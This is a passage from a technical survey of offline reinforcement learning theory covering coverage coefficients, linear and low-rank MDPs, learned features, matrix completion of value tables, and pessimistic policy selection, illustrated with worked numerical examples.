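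### Evaluating one policy takes less

For the overall failure probability of a single policy, coverage of the policy's mean feature is enough, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the exact error formula of the previous section. In a linear model, the error at step h is φ(s,a)·Δ_h, where Δ_h is the error in that step's regression weights and is the same for every pair. Averaging over the policy's visits therefore gives

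estimated − true = Σ_h v_h·Δ_h, where v_h = E_{d_h^π}[φ(s,a)]

is the policy's mean feature at step h. Cauchy–Schwarz now applies to v_h directly, so the error is at most β times the sum over steps of the widths √(v_hᵀ Λ⁻¹ v_h). The width of an average is never larger than the average of the widths, and it can be much smaller.

Suppose the running example has a third feature, whose signed measure μ_3 has total zero, so it adds probability to some next states and removes the same amount from others. The third feature is 0 at every recorded state-action pair. Two untried actions have features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The data contain no evidence about μ_3, so each action has a width of 0.50, and neither has a useful bound.

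Suppose the target policy instead chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step. Its mean feature is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with a width of 0.052. The effects of μ_3 cancel, whatever μ_3 is, and the next state is an equal mixture of draws from μ_1 and μ_2. The data determine the policy's failure probability as well as they did for the single untried action, even though the density ratio and the relative condition number are both infinite. But the cancellation must be nearly exact. If the policy chooses between the actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the third entry of the mean feature is 0.1 and the width is 0.11, and more data without the third feature cannot bring the width below 0.1.

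*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) turns this into a bound that a verifier can compute. The mean feature v_h depends on the unknown dynamics, but the estimated model's version can replace it, as with the simulation lemma. Under the paper's assumptions, the mean feature at each step is a linear function of the one before, so a d × d matrix is enough to track the policy's mean feature through an episode. The same regression estimates this matrix. The data may come from a single long trajectory under a behaviour policy that changes over time.

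However, the theorem's constants are large. In the running example with 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the confidence factor is about 74. Multiplying it by the width of 0.052 gives an error bound of 3.9 for a single step, where the reward is at most 1. The theorem gives a useful guarantee only with far more than 1,000 transitions.

*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) proves a bound of the same form for a deliberately low estimate of a policy's value. If the features are exact, the estimate's error is at most twice the sum over steps of a confidence factor times the width of v_h. When values are at most 1, this confidence factor grows with √d, up to logarithms. The factor in Jin, Yang and Wang grows with d because they subtract the width from the value estimates as a penalty, which enlarges the family of possible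 estimates. Zanette and colleagues change the regression weights instead, so the estimates remain linear in the features.

### No method can do much better when evaluating one policy

Duan and Wang prove an upper bound on the error of their regression method and a nearly matching lower bound for every method, so the width of the mean feature in these bounds is not an artefact of using regression.

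The mismatch between policy and data can be measured by the largest value, over functions g in the linear class, of the squared average of g under the target policy divided by the average of g² under the data. For a linear class, this is the mean-feature coefficient vᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ v. The average under the policy gives more weight to early steps, because an error there affects the rest of the episode, and D denotes the coefficient with this weighting. For horizon H, rewards of up to 1 per step and N transitions, the error of the regression method is at most of order H² √(D/N), plus a term that shrinks faster with N. Total reward can be as large as H, so the error bound relative to that maximum grows linearly with H, as in the simulation lemma. With one-hot features, D is the average squared density ratio from the previous section.

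Like the argument with P_0 and P_1, the lower bound compares two systems that can't be reliably distinguished from the data. The second system is the first with its transition model changed slightly in a feature direction x. At a pair with feature φ, the change moves an amount of probability proportional to φ·x from next states with low value to next states with high value. The change can't be reliably detected from N transitions if xᵀ Σ_ρ x is below about 1/N. It alters the target policy's value by an amount proportional to v·x, where v is now the sum of the mean features weighted by the number of steps remaining. The largest value of v·x under the constraint on x is √(vᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ v / N). The width therefore measures how much the policy's value can change without the change being detectable from the data.

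The theorem assumes that some states have high value and others low value under the target policy, and that the system has at least some minimum probability of moving from any state to each group. Then, for large enough N and any method, there is a model close to the original on which the method's error is at least a constant times the mismatch term, with probability at least 1/6. The lower bound therefore doesn't depend on an unusual example.

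Both results apply to large datasets. The upper bound requires N to exceed an expression of order d·H³ with a large constant. For d = 2, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is at least three million transitions, even when the coverage terms are as small as possible. The theorems identify the quantity that governs the error, but they are less useful for computing the error from a modest dataset.

The example illustrating the lower bound also shows that visiting every state isn't enough. The behaviour policy spends half its time in a high-value state and half in a low-value state. Its feature is (z, 1−z) in the high-value state and (1−z, z) in the low-value state. The target policy takes other actions, and its mean feature is always (1, 0). The coefficient is 1 + 1/(2z − 1)², which is 5 at z = 3/4, 101 at z = 0.55, and infinite at z = 1/2. At z = 1/2, the recorded features are identical in the two states,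 so the data cover only one direction in feature space even though they cover both states equally.

### What the regression bound doesn't cover

The bound with β = 3.5 holds for one function f, fixed in advance. Allowing for a million functions raises β only to 4.8, because β depends on their number only through a logarithm. But an accurate next-state distribution would require such a bound for all functions with values between 0 and 1, and no such bound can hold. Duan and Wang show that the regression is equivalent to using an estimated transition model that places a weight on each recorded next state. If the next state is a continuous quantity, no value is likely to occur twice. With little ridge penalty, the estimated model can give a probability close to 1 to the event that the next state is one of the 1,000 already recorded, while the true probability is 0. The total variation error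 is then about 1, although the model predicts the average of any particular f well. The maximum-likelihood bound in the previous section limits total variation directly, but only on average over the data.

As Duan and Wang note, the estimated transition may also fail to be a probability distribution, which happens easily when the model extrapolates. Suppose half of the records have feature (0.8, 0.2) and half have (0.2, 0.8). The feature (1, 0) is 4/3 of the first vector minus 1/3 of the second. With a negligible ridge penalty, the estimate at (1, 0) is the same combination of the two groups' recorded next-state distributions, so any next state seen only in the second group gets a negative probability. Averages of f can still be accurate, but a verifier can't simulate episodes from such a model.

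The regression bound can fail for a policy chosen after looking at the data. For example, a policy might take a safe action at every state in the log and a dangerous one everywhere else. The regression uses the policy's value only at recorded next states, where the policy is safe, so it predicts no failures. But when the policy runs in a system with continuous states, it almost always takes the dangerous action. The maximum-likelihood guarantee covers this policy because it limits the error of the whole distribution. For regression, the confidence factor must allow for every policy that might be chosen. Zanette and colleagues do this for policies that choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(φ(s,a)·θ), where θ has d entries.

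Jin, Yang and Wang face the same dependence, because each regression uses a value estimate from the step after it. They avoid it by using a separate part of the data for each step. This lowers the confidence factor from order d·H to order √d·H, up to logarithmic factors, but leaves each regression with 1/H of the episodes. Splitting the data therefore gives a smaller error bound when the horizon is shorter than the number of features.

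All of these bounds require the features to be correct at the unvisited pair. Zanette and colleagues allow one-step predictions to depart from linearity by up to ν at every pair, which increases the confidence factor by ν√n, where n is the number of records for that step. Because widths shrink like 1/√n, the product of this increase and the width doesn't shrink with more data. In the running example it stays at about 1.7ν. The bound ν must also hold at pairs with no data, where we can't check it from the log. If the untried action's feature is actually (0, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5), its failure probability is p_2, or about 0.10 per step on the counts above, and more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value of 0.054.

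## What can be guaranteed when the features must be learned

In a low-rank MDP, the learner chooses φ from a class of candidate maps and fits it together with μ by maximum likelihood. The fitted model P̂ has its own features φ̂ and next-state factors μ̂. Its average error under the data is still small, but the error bound at every state-action pair no longer holds.

### Two feature maps that fit the data equally well

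Suppose the class contains two feature maps for the running example. Both assign (1,0) to the pairs behind the 900 transitions and (0,1) to the pairs behind the other 100. Map A assigns (0.5, 0.5) to the untried action, and map B assigns it (0,1). With the same μ_1 and μ_2, each recorded transition has the same probability under both models, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. If p_1 = 0.01 and p_2 = 0.10, the untried action fails with probability 0.055 per step under map A and 0.10 under map B.

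A verifier can't detect the problem from the elliptical width. As with the incorrect feature in the previous section, more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With a hundred times as many transitions, a verifier who adopts map A gets an interval from 0.034 to 0.076, but the true value is 0.10 if map B is correct.

With known features, the prediction error at a state-action pair (s,a) is φ(s,a)·(ŵ − w), where ŵ − w is the same for every pair. With learned features, the error is φ̂(s,a)·ŵ − φ(s,a)·w. Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, point out that the fitted model and the true one don't share a representation. This leaves no common feature to factor out before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

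The error is linear in the 2d numbers obtained by writing the two feature vectors side by side, but half of those numbers come from the unknown map. In the example, with A fitted and B true, the combined vectors at the recorded pairs span only two of the four dimensions. The combined vector at the untried action lies partly outside that span, and its width stays above 0.50 no matter how many records there are. A bound at a single pair therefore holds only if all the maps that fit the data agree at that pair.

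Jiang and Xie describe the same obstacle for value functions. The regression analysis relies on the fact that the functions linear in one map form a d-dimensional space. The union of these spaces over all candidate maps isn't a linear space, because adding a function linear in map A to one linear in map B can give a function that is linear in neither. Some nonlinear classes also allow a bound at every point. The usual condition is a small eluder dimension, which roughly limits how often a new point can be surprising after many observations. Uehara and colleagues know of no classes that meet this condition beyond linear models and, under strong assumptions, generalised linear ones.

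Some ambiguities in the features don't matter. Multiplying φ by an invertible matrix and adjusting μ to compensate changes neither the transition probabilities nor the relative condition number. If μ_1 and μ_2 are almost equal, almost any mixing proportions give an accurate model. Agarwal and colleagues warn that "even if the model is accurate, the features may not be". Guarantees for learned features therefore concern the model's transition probabilities, not the features themselves.

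### Stepping back to the previous pair

An average guarantee is still possible for a policy that differs from the behaviour policy. Let g(s,a) be the total variation distance between P̂ and P at (s,a). Maximum likelihood keeps the average of g² under ρ small, and applying the simulation lemma requires the average of g under the target policy's occupancy d^π. Because g depends on the fitted features, it may be very irregular, but its average over the next state is a simple function of the preceding state-action pair.

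Use the discounted convention, and let ρ be the occupancy of the behaviour policy π_b, with the same start distribution as the target policy. Every pair that the target policy visits either starts the process or follows an earlier pair, so

E_{d^π}[g] = (1 − γ) G_0 + γ E_{d^π}[G(s,a)].

G_0 is the average of g at the first pair the target policy visits. G(s,a) is the average of g at the pair that comes after (s,a), when the true P generates the next state and the target policy picks the next action. Because P is low-rank, this average is linear in the true feature:

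G(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w, where w = Σ_{s'} μ(s') Σ_{a'} π(a'|s') g(s',a').

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now applies, because both sides of the comparison use the same φ:

E_{d^π}[G] ≤ W_π · √(E_ρ[G²]), where W_π = E_{d^π}[√(φᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ φ)].

W_π is the average elliptical width of the previous pair's true feature. It uses the second-moment matrix Σ_ρ instead of Λ, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

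What remains is to bound E_ρ[G²] by the error that maximum likelihood controls. This takes three steps.

1. The square of an average is at most the average of the square. E_ρ[G²] is therefore at most the average of g² at the pair that follows a draw from ρ, with the target policy picking the action.
2. Let ω be the largest value of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over all states and actions. If the behaviour policy picks the action instead, the average of g² falls by a factor of at most ω.
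3. A pair that follows a pair from ρ under the behaviour policy is itself part of ρ. Such pairs make up a share γ of ρ, so the average of g² over them is at most E_ρ[g²]/γ.

Together these give E_ρ[G²] ≤ (ω/γ) E_ρ[g²]. Starting pairs make up the remaining share 1 − γ of ρ, so the same reasoning gives G_0² ≤ ω E_ρ[g²]/(1 − γ). Substituting both bounds,

E_{d^π}[g] ≤ (√γ · W_π + √(1 − γ)) · √(ω E_ρ[g²]).

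The relative condition number enters through w. By definition, the mean square of φ·w under the target policy is at most κ_π times its mean square under the data, so √κ_π can replace W_π. Since √(γκ_π) + √(1 − γ) is at most √(κ_π + 1), the result simplifies to

E_{d^π}[g] ≤ √((κ_π + 1) · ω · E_ρ[g²]).

This bound has the same form as the density-ratio bound, with (κ_π + 1)ω in place of C_π. Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of four actions with equal probability and κ_π = 2.78. Then ω is at most 4 and the product is at most 15.1. With a million candidate models and 10,000 transitions, the average total variation error under the target policy is at most 0.23. Guaranteeing a total error of at most 0.05 over about 10 steps would take some 20 million transitions.

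Uehara and colleagues call their version a one-step-back inequality. It has an extra ridge term, and their bound on the average width is larger by a factor of √d. Agarwal and colleagues had already used the idea in their exploration algorithm, where they measure coverage at one step by the second moments of the true features at the previous step.

The argument requires the transition probabilities to have exactly rank d. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists learning without this assumption as an open problem, partly because errors in the learned features affect the value estimates in ways that are hard to separate.

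### The action ratio

The running example shows why the bound must depend on ω. The relative condition number of the target policy is 2.78 under map A and 10 under map B. Either value would give a useful guarantee if the verifier knew the map. But the behaviour policy never took the target policy's action, so ω is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This is the right result because the data can't distinguish the two maps.

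If μ_1 and μ_2 share no next states, ten logged transitions from the action would usually be enough to rule out one of the maps. Under map A, about half of them would end in states that only μ_1 can produce, and the chance that none would is 1 in 1,024.

Uehara and colleagues define ω as the largest value of 1/π_b(a|s), which covers all target policies. They consider a finite ω a mild requirement because it doesn't involve the unknown transition probabilities. A verifier who knows the behaviour policy can compute ω. Requiring ω to be finite is much weaker than requiring every state-action pair to have a minimum weight in the data.

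It isn't always mild in practice, though. If a hospital always followed one protocol, ω is infinite for every policy that departs from it. With many actions, ω is large even for the best possible behaviour policy, because some action in each state has probability at most 1/|A|. Agarwal and colleagues have a similar dependence on the number of actions in their bounds, which they believe can't be avoided without further assumptions about the candidate feature maps.

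Step 3 also relies on the data being whole trajectories, in which every next state except the last also has a recorded action. In a dataset of isolated transitions, next states may never appear as starting points, which leaves the learner with no evidence about what happens after them.

### Coverage in features nobody knows

κ_π in this bound refers to the true feature map only. Uehara and Sun emphasise this property for low-rank MDPs, where their pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that stays within the directions covered by the data, as measured by the true features. Uehara and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee with an algorithm that is easier to run.

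They compare it with the bound an earlier value-based method would give for the same problem. That bound requires the relative condition number to be finite for every candidate map, with the reward added as an extra feature, and its error shrinks only as n^(−1/5), compared with n^(−1/2) for their own algorithm. The requirement can fail because of a badly wrong map that the data would rule out immediately.

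The verifier can't compute κ_π, but the argument also works inside the learned model. Let d̂^π be the target policy's occupancy when P̂ generates the next states. The average of g at the next pair is then linear in φ̂, since P̂ is low-rank with features φ̂. Under ρ, it differs from G(s,a) by at most the error g(s,a) at the same pair, because g lies between 0 and 1. The root mean square under the data therefore grows by at most √(E_ρ[g²]), and the rest of the derivation goes through:

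E_{d̂^π}[g] ≤ (2√γ · Ŵ_π + √(1 − γ)) · √(ω E_ρ[g²]).

Ŵ_π is the average width of the learned features in simulated episodes. The verifier can estimate it by running the target policy in P̂ and comparing the features of the simulated pairs with those in the log. Since the simulation lemma also holds with the learned model's occupancy, the inequality bounds the error in the policy's estimated value. The pessimistic algorithms in the next section also use learned widths as a penalty that is valid on average, not as an error bound at each pair.

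Learned widths alone can be misleading. In the running example, if the learner happens to choose map A, Ŵ_π is 1.67, which suggests good coverage even though the action was never tried. The only factor in the bound that shows this is ω, which is infinite.

### Regions the data rarely or never visit

The derivation didn't use the fact that g is a model error. It works for any function with values between 0 and 1, including one that equals 1 on a set of pairs Z and 0 elsewhere. The consequence below isn't one of the theorems in Uehara and colleagues' paper, but it follows from the inequality in one line. With d^π(Z) and ρ(Z) for the probabilities of the set,

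d^π(Z) ≤ √((κ_π + 1) · ω · ρ(Z)).

If ρ(Z) is zero, d^π(Z) is also zero. So if the relative condition number and the action ratio are finite, and the two policies share a start distribution, the target policy never visits pairs that have zero probability under the data distribution.

For a set with a small positive probability, the inequality still allows the target policy to go there much more often than the behaviour policy did. For example, if (κ_π + 1)ω is 15.1 and Z holds one millionth of the data distribution, the target policy may spend up to 0.4% of its time in Z, nearly 4,000 times the share in the data. The guarantee remains valid because the bound on the average error doesn't depend on the density ratio. It extends to regions that are rare in the data, but not to regions outside the data's support.

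Any policy that leaves the support has an infinite ω or an infinite κ_π. If the policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes, ω is infinite. If it takes only actions that the behaviour policy also takes but reaches a new state s', then φ(s,a)·μ(s') is zero at every pair in the data and positive at some pair that the target policy visits. The direction μ(s') then has zero second moment under the data and a positive one under the target policy, so κ_π is infinite.

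With known features, the verifier could bound the error at an action outside the support. When the features must be learned, it can do so only if the data show how the action mixes μ_1 and μ_2.

"Support" in this argument means the support of the distribution ρ, and a particular log may miss much of it. With continuous states, the target policy will almost never revisit a recorded state exactly. The average guarantee still covers the states in between because the class of candidates limits how much a model can vary between recorded states.

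### Low rank without a class of candidates

Low rank alone gives no such limit. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with a system that has M states, two actions and rank 2. An episode starts in one of the M states at random. In each state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. A list of M bits records which action leads to the good state from each starting state, and any list is possible.

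The system has rank 2 for every list, because there are only two possible next states. The feature of a pair is (1,0) if the action is good and (0,1) if it isn't. A learner who knew this feature map would know which pairs share an outcome, and could learn from one episode which outcome is the good one.

Without the map, each episode reveals the correct action in only one state. After n ≤ M/2 episodes, the probability that a given state has not come up is at least one half. In a state that has not come up, any rule for choosing the action is wrong half the time, on average over the possible lists. The learned policy's average error is therefore at least 1/4. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, it is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/8.

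Agarwal and colleagues state the result for horizon 2, counting an initial step that draws the starting state. For any algorithm that collects at most M/2 trajectories, there is a system of this kind in which, with probability at least 1/8, the algorithm's policy is at least 1/8 worse than the best one. With a million states, 500,000 trajectories aren't enough to rule this out. The result holds even when the learner chooses its own actions, so it isn't specific to offline data.

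The cause is the number of possible feature maps, 2^M, rather than poor coverage. If the behaviour policy picks actions at random, the density ratio, the relative condition number and ω are all 2 for the best policy. The logarithm of 2^M is about 0.69M, so the maximum-likelihood bound also requires a number of transitions proportional to M. If the learner instead knew that the list was one of 1,000 lists drawn at random, each episode would rule out about half of the remaining wrong lists, and after 20 episodes the chance that any were left would be below 1 in 1,000.

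The result concerns finding a good policy, and judging a single fixed policy is much easier in this system. If the log contains random actions, about half the records use the action the policy would have chosen. The share of those records that end in the bad state estimates the policy's failure probability, with accuracy that doesn't depend on M. As with regression, this works only if someone fixed the policy before seeing the log.

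### Filling in a table of values

In finite problems, another low-rank assumption allows estimates outside the support without a class of candidate features. Xi, Yu and Chen (2023), in *Matrix Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank Structure*, assume that every policy's values at a given step form a table of rank at most d, with S rows for the states and A columns for the actions.

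Xi and colleagues assume a structure that separates the current state from the current action, whereas a low-rank MDP separates the current pair (s,a) from the next state. The transition probabilities must be a sum of at most d/2 terms, each the product of a factor that depends on the action and one that depends on the state. The next state may appear in either factor but must appear in the same one throughout. The reward table must also have rank at most d/2. Some systems satisfy both assumptions, but a low-rank MDP may have a high-rank table of values.

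Knowing the rank of a table can be enough to determine a missing entry. Suppose a table lists failure probabilities for two states and two actions. In state 1, action 1 fails with probability 0.1 and action 2 with probability 0.2. In state 2, action 1 fails with probability 0.3, and nobody has tried action 2. If the table has rank 1, its rows are proportional, so the missing entry must be 0.6. If the rank may be 2, the missing entry can be any probability.

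The algorithm of Xi and colleagues works backwards from the last step and does two things at each step.

1. For each recorded pair, it adds the reward to the average estimated value of the next state, using the recorded transition frequencies and the target policy's next actions.
2. It fills in the rest of the table with the matrix that has the smallest max norm among those that match the recorded entries and have no entry larger than the number of remaining steps.

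The estimate of the policy's value is then the average of the first step's table over the starting states and the policy's first actions. The max norm, which a computer can minimise efficiently, is a substitute for the rank. It is the length of the longest row of U times the length of the longest row of V, minimised over all ways of writing the table as a product UVᵀ.

Minimising the max norm doesn't always find the lowest-rank table. In the two-by-two example, the smallest possible max norm is 0.3, and every table that attains it fills in the missing entry with at most 0.28 instead of 0.6. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over the target policy's visits, not to individual entries.

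### The operator discrepancy

In place of a density ratio, Xi and colleagues use the operator discrepancy between the occupancies of the two policies at each step, written as tables β_t for the behaviour policy and θ_t for the target policy:

Dis(β_t, θ_t) = the smallest ‖q − θ_t‖ over all distributions q whose support lies inside that of β_t.

The norm is the operator norm, which is the largest singular value. The discrepancy is zero exactly when the data cover every pair that the target policy visits, and it is always finite. If the transition probabilities at recorded pairs are known exactly, the error of the estimated value is at most

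2H √(dSA) · Σ_t Dis(β_t, θ_t).

The estimated table matches the data at recorded pairs, so its average one-step error under any q supported on those pairs is zero. The average error under θ_t is therefore at most the operator norm of q − θ_t times the sum of the singular values of the error table. This sum is below 2H√(dSA) because the max norm is small.

Their main example has n states and n actions, and the next state is uniformly random whatever the policy does. In each state, the behaviour policy picks uniformly from a random set of m actions, and the target policy does the same with an independently chosen set. The target policy then almost certainly takes some actions that have no records in the state where it takes them, so the density ratio is infinite. The error is still at most of order H²√(d log(nH)/m), with probability at least 1 − 1/n. If each policy uses half of the actions,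 the bound goes to zero as n grows.

For an error of 10% of the largest possible value, with H = 10 and d = 2, each set needs about 300,000 actions even if the unspecified constant is 1. The example therefore isn't practical, but it shows that a finite guarantee is possible where the density ratio is infinite. Xi and colleagues report no experiments and leave open whether their bounds are the best possible.

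### What each row and column must contain

The method can't handle an action that was never taken in any state in the data, because every q in the definition of the discrepancy then has zeros in that action's column. The operator norm of a matrix is at least the length of any of its columns. So if the target policy takes the action with probability p at some step, the discrepancy at that step is at least p/√S, however the policy spreads the action over the states. The error bound is then at least 2Hp√(dA). With d = 2 and 10 actions, it exceeds H, the largest possible value, once p is above about 0.11.

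A state with no records leaves an empty row. If the target policy reaches that state with probability p, the error bound is at least 2Hp√(dS). With 1,000 states, this exceeds H when p is above 0.011.

The problem goes beyond the bound. In a table of rank 1, all columns are multiples of one pattern, and the multiple for an empty column can't be determined. In a table of rank r, each row is a combination of r patterns with r unknown weights, so in general every row and every column needs at least r recorded entries. The running example doesn't meet this requirement, because the target policy always takes an action that has no records in any state. A known feature map could still give an error bound there.

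This also explains why the example with random sets of actions works. The proof treats the recorded entries as independent across states, so an action missing in one state usually has records in others. If all states shared the same set of m actions, the columns for the other actions would be empty.

With K recorded trajectories, ‖β_t − θ_t‖ replaces the discrepancy in the bound, and there is an additional term of order H²√(d(S + A) log(HS/δ)/K). Even when the target policy is the behaviour policy, K must grow in proportion to S + A to keep this term below a fixed size. This is consistent with the result for M states and two actions, where the number of trajectories must also grow with M. Assuming rank 2 adds no information about a table with two columns, because its rank is always at most 2.

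The discrepancy also depends on the target policy's occupancy, which a verifier doesn't know when there are several steps. Xi and colleagues bound it by the differences between the two policies' action probabilities, but the effect of a difference can grow by a factor of √(dS²A) with every later step. With d = 2, S = 100 states and A = 10 actions, the factor is about 450. The verifier can compute the discrepancy only when there is a single decision, because the occupancy then follows directly from the starting distribution and the policy.

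## Pessimistic estimates and coverage of a single policy

Most of the coverage coefficients in the earlier sections depend on the unknown dynamics, so a learner comparing many policies can't tell which estimates to trust. A pessimistic learner judges each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. A policy that the data cover badly then gets a low score, without anyone computing its coefficient, and loses to a policy with a decent value and good coverage. For this method to find a good policy, the data need to cover only one good policy. Covering every policy was impossible in the tree with |A|^H leaves.

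### Choosing by lower bounds

Suppose a clinic has records of 101 treatments. One has been given to 10,000 patients and fails with probability 0.1. Each of the other 100 has been given to five patients and fails with probability 0.3. Each of these 100 has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of showing no failures in its five records, so at least one of them almost certainly shows none. A clinic that picks the treatment with the lowest observed failure rate therefore nearly always picks one that fails three times as often as the best.

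The clinic can prevent this by comparing upper confidence bounds on the failure rates that hold for all 101 treatments at once, at the 95% level. A treatment with no failures in five records has an upper bound of 0.78. The treatment with 10,000 records has an upper bound of about 0.11, so the clinic picks it.

Jiang and Xie give the general argument for a choice among actions with uncertain rewards. Let R(a) be the true mean reward of action a and R⁻(a) a lower bound on it, and let â be the action with the highest lower bound. For any comparison action b,

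R(b) − R(â) ≤ R(b) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(b) − R⁻(b).

The first inequality holds because R⁻(â) is at most R(â), and the second because â has the highest lower bound. The right-hand side is the gap between the comparison action's value and its lower bound. Poorly sampled alternatives affect this gap only because the confidence level must account for their number. If the action is chosen by point estimates instead, the loss depends on the largest error among all the actions. The comparison action can be the best one or, if there is little data on the best one, any other action with good results in the data.

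Another cautious rule is to minimise the worst possible shortfall from the best option, known as regret. Jiang and Xie point out that this can lead to a different choice from pessimism. Suppose action A is known to have value 0.5 and action B has a value somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Pessimism picks A, which may fall short of B by 0.3. Choosing between them at random with equal probability limits the shortfall to 0.15. A learner who mainly fears missing a better option may prefer to minimise regret, but bounding a failure probability requires the lowest value.

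### Subtracting the elliptical width

With several steps, the same selection effect operates at every state. Jin, Yang and Wang separate it from ordinary estimation error. Let ι_h(s,a) be the amount by which the estimated value at a pair is too low, compared with the true average of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The shortfall of the learned policy π̂ against the best policy π* is then

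V^{π*} − V^{π̂} = −Σ_h E_{π̂}[ι_h] + Σ_h E_{π*}[ι_h] + (optimisation error),

where the optimisation error is at most zero if π̂ always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Jin, Yang and Wang call the first sum spurious correlation. The policy π̂ and the errors come from the same data, so π̂ favours pairs whose estimates are too high by chance, as the clinic favoured treatments with five records. They call the second sum intrinsic uncertainty. It contains only the estimation errors along the path of π*, and π* doesn't depend on the data.

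If no estimate is too high, ι_h is never negative, and the spurious correlation can't add to the shortfall. If a penalty Γ_h(s,a) is at least as large as the estimation error at every state-action pair, subtracting it from the estimate keeps ι_h between 0 and 2Γ_h, so the shortfall is at most 2 Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ_h].

In a linear MDP with known features, the confidence factor β times the elliptical width is such a penalty. Pessimistic value iteration runs the backward ridge regression from the section on known features and adds two operations at each step.

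1. It subtracts β times the elliptical width from the prediction at each pair, and clips the result to lie between 0 and the number of remaining steps.
2. In each state, it takes the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's estimated value.

When all 1,000 transitions in the running example have feature (1,0), the regression predicts a lower failure probability for the untried action (0.005) than for the recorded kind (0.010), so a learner who trusts the predictions takes the untried action. For failure probabilities, the pessimistic rule adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. With β = 3.2, the recorded kind has an upper bound of 0.11 and the untried action has no upper bound below 1, so the pessimistic learner takes the recorded kind.

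Jin, Yang and Wang prove that, with ridge parameter 1 and β of order d·H up to a logarithmic factor, the following holds from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ξ:

V^{π*} − V^{π̂} ≤ 2β Σ_h E_{π*}[√(φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ)],

where Λ_h is the matrix Λ for step h. Like the error bound at each pair, the theorem needs no assumption about coverage, but its right-hand side is large if the data cover π* badly.

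In a tabular system with deterministic transitions, the sum becomes Σ_h 1/√(N_h + 1), where N_h is the number of times the data contain the state-action pair that π* visits at step h. Suppose 400 of 10,000 episodes follow the best path for all 10 steps and the other 9,600 go to bad states. The sum is 10/√401 = 0.50, the same as if the data contained only the 400 good episodes. The learned policy can therefore be much better than the behaviour policy, even though the learner isn't told which episodes were good.

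A corollary of the theorem gives a rate in the number of episodes K. Suppose that, from every starting state and at every step h, Λ_h is at least I + c†K·Σ_{π*,h} with high probability. Here Σ_{π*,h} is the second-moment matrix of π* at step h, and c† is a positive constant that corresponds to 1/κ for the best policy. The average width along the path is then at most √(d/(c†K)), and the shortfall is of order d^{3/2} H²/√K, up to logarithms. If Σ_{π*,h} has a fixed small rank, the power of d falls from 3/2 to 1.

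Under these rates, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 takes about seven million episodes when d = 2, H = 10, ξ = 0.05, the unspecified constant in β is 1, and the data come from π* itself. The total reward in this case can be as large as 10.

Jin, Yang and Wang also prove that the sum of widths can't be replaced by something smaller in general. For any method, there are a linear MDP, a starting state and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the shortfall to the sum of widths is at least a fixed constant. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of β, which is of order d·H. Jin, Yang and Wang conclude that the learned policy is a "best effort" given the data. But the hard case depends on the method, so the result doesn't rule out another method doing better on a particular dataset.

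Under the Bayesian interpretation of the width, one more record at a state-action pair with a small width u gives about u²/2 nats of information about the regression weights. The bound on the learned policy's shortfall is therefore large when more records along the best policy's path would be informative.

### The worst model in a version space

Elliptical widths require known features. Uehara and Sun's constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO) applies to any class of models that contains the true one. It has three steps.

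1. Fit the maximum-likelihood model P̂.
2. Keep every candidate whose squared total variation distance from P̂, averaged over the recorded pairs, is at most a threshold of order log(|𝓜|/δ)/n. These candidates form the version space.
3. For each policy, find its lowest value under any model in the version space. Output the policy whose lowest value is highest.

A second form of the algorithm keeps the candidates whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, which is easier to check. A short calculation shows that this form is likely to keep the true model P. For any candidate M, the product of the ratios M(s'|s,a)/P(s'|s,a) over all records has expected value at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches |𝓜|/δ with probability at most δ/|𝓜|. Summing over the candidates gives a probability of at most δ that any of them fits the data this much better than P. With a million candidates and δ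 = 0.05, a model can therefore be safely discarded once another makes the data 20 million times more probable. The records don't have to be independent, so the calculation also covers logs of whole trajectories in which earlier outcomes influenced later actions.

If P is in the version space, each policy's lowest value over the version space is at most its true value. This holds for all policies at once, including policies chosen after seeing the data and policies whose actions depend on the whole history. The argument about actions therefore also applies to policies, and the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate falls short of a comparison policy by at most the amount by which the estimate understates the comparison policy's value.

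To bound this amount, Uehara and Sun define the model-based concentrability coefficient

C†_π = sup over P' in 𝓜 of E_{d^π}[TV(P', P)²] / E_ρ[TV(P', P)²].

It is the largest factor by which any candidate's mean squared error grows on moving from the data distribution to the policy's occupancy. Every model in the version space has a small error under the data, because both it and P are close to P̂. The coefficient carries this over to the comparison policy, and the simulation lemma converts it into an error in the value. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every comparison policy π at once,

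V^π − V^{π̂} ≤ c (1 − γ)⁻² √(C†_π log(c'|𝓜|/δ) / n),

for constants c and c' and rewards of up to 1 per step. Relative to the largest possible total reward, the error again grows linearly with the effective horizon. A version of the theorem for infinite classes replaces the number of models with a measure of the richness of the class.

C†_π is never larger than the density ratio, and the two are equal in the tabular case. C†_π depends on which errors are possible within the model class. In the running example with known features, the density ratio is infinite but C†_π is at most 2.78, because a candidate's error at the untried action is at most the average of its errors at the two recorded kinds of pair. If the class contains both feature maps A and B from the previous section, C†_π is infinite, because a wrong map can have zero error on the data and a positive error at the untried action.

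CPPO never uses C†_π, so the guarantee improves automatically when the class has helpful structure. In a factored system, where the state has several components that each depend on only a few others, density ratios for the individual factors are enough. For a low-rank MDP with unknown features, the one-step-back argument gives

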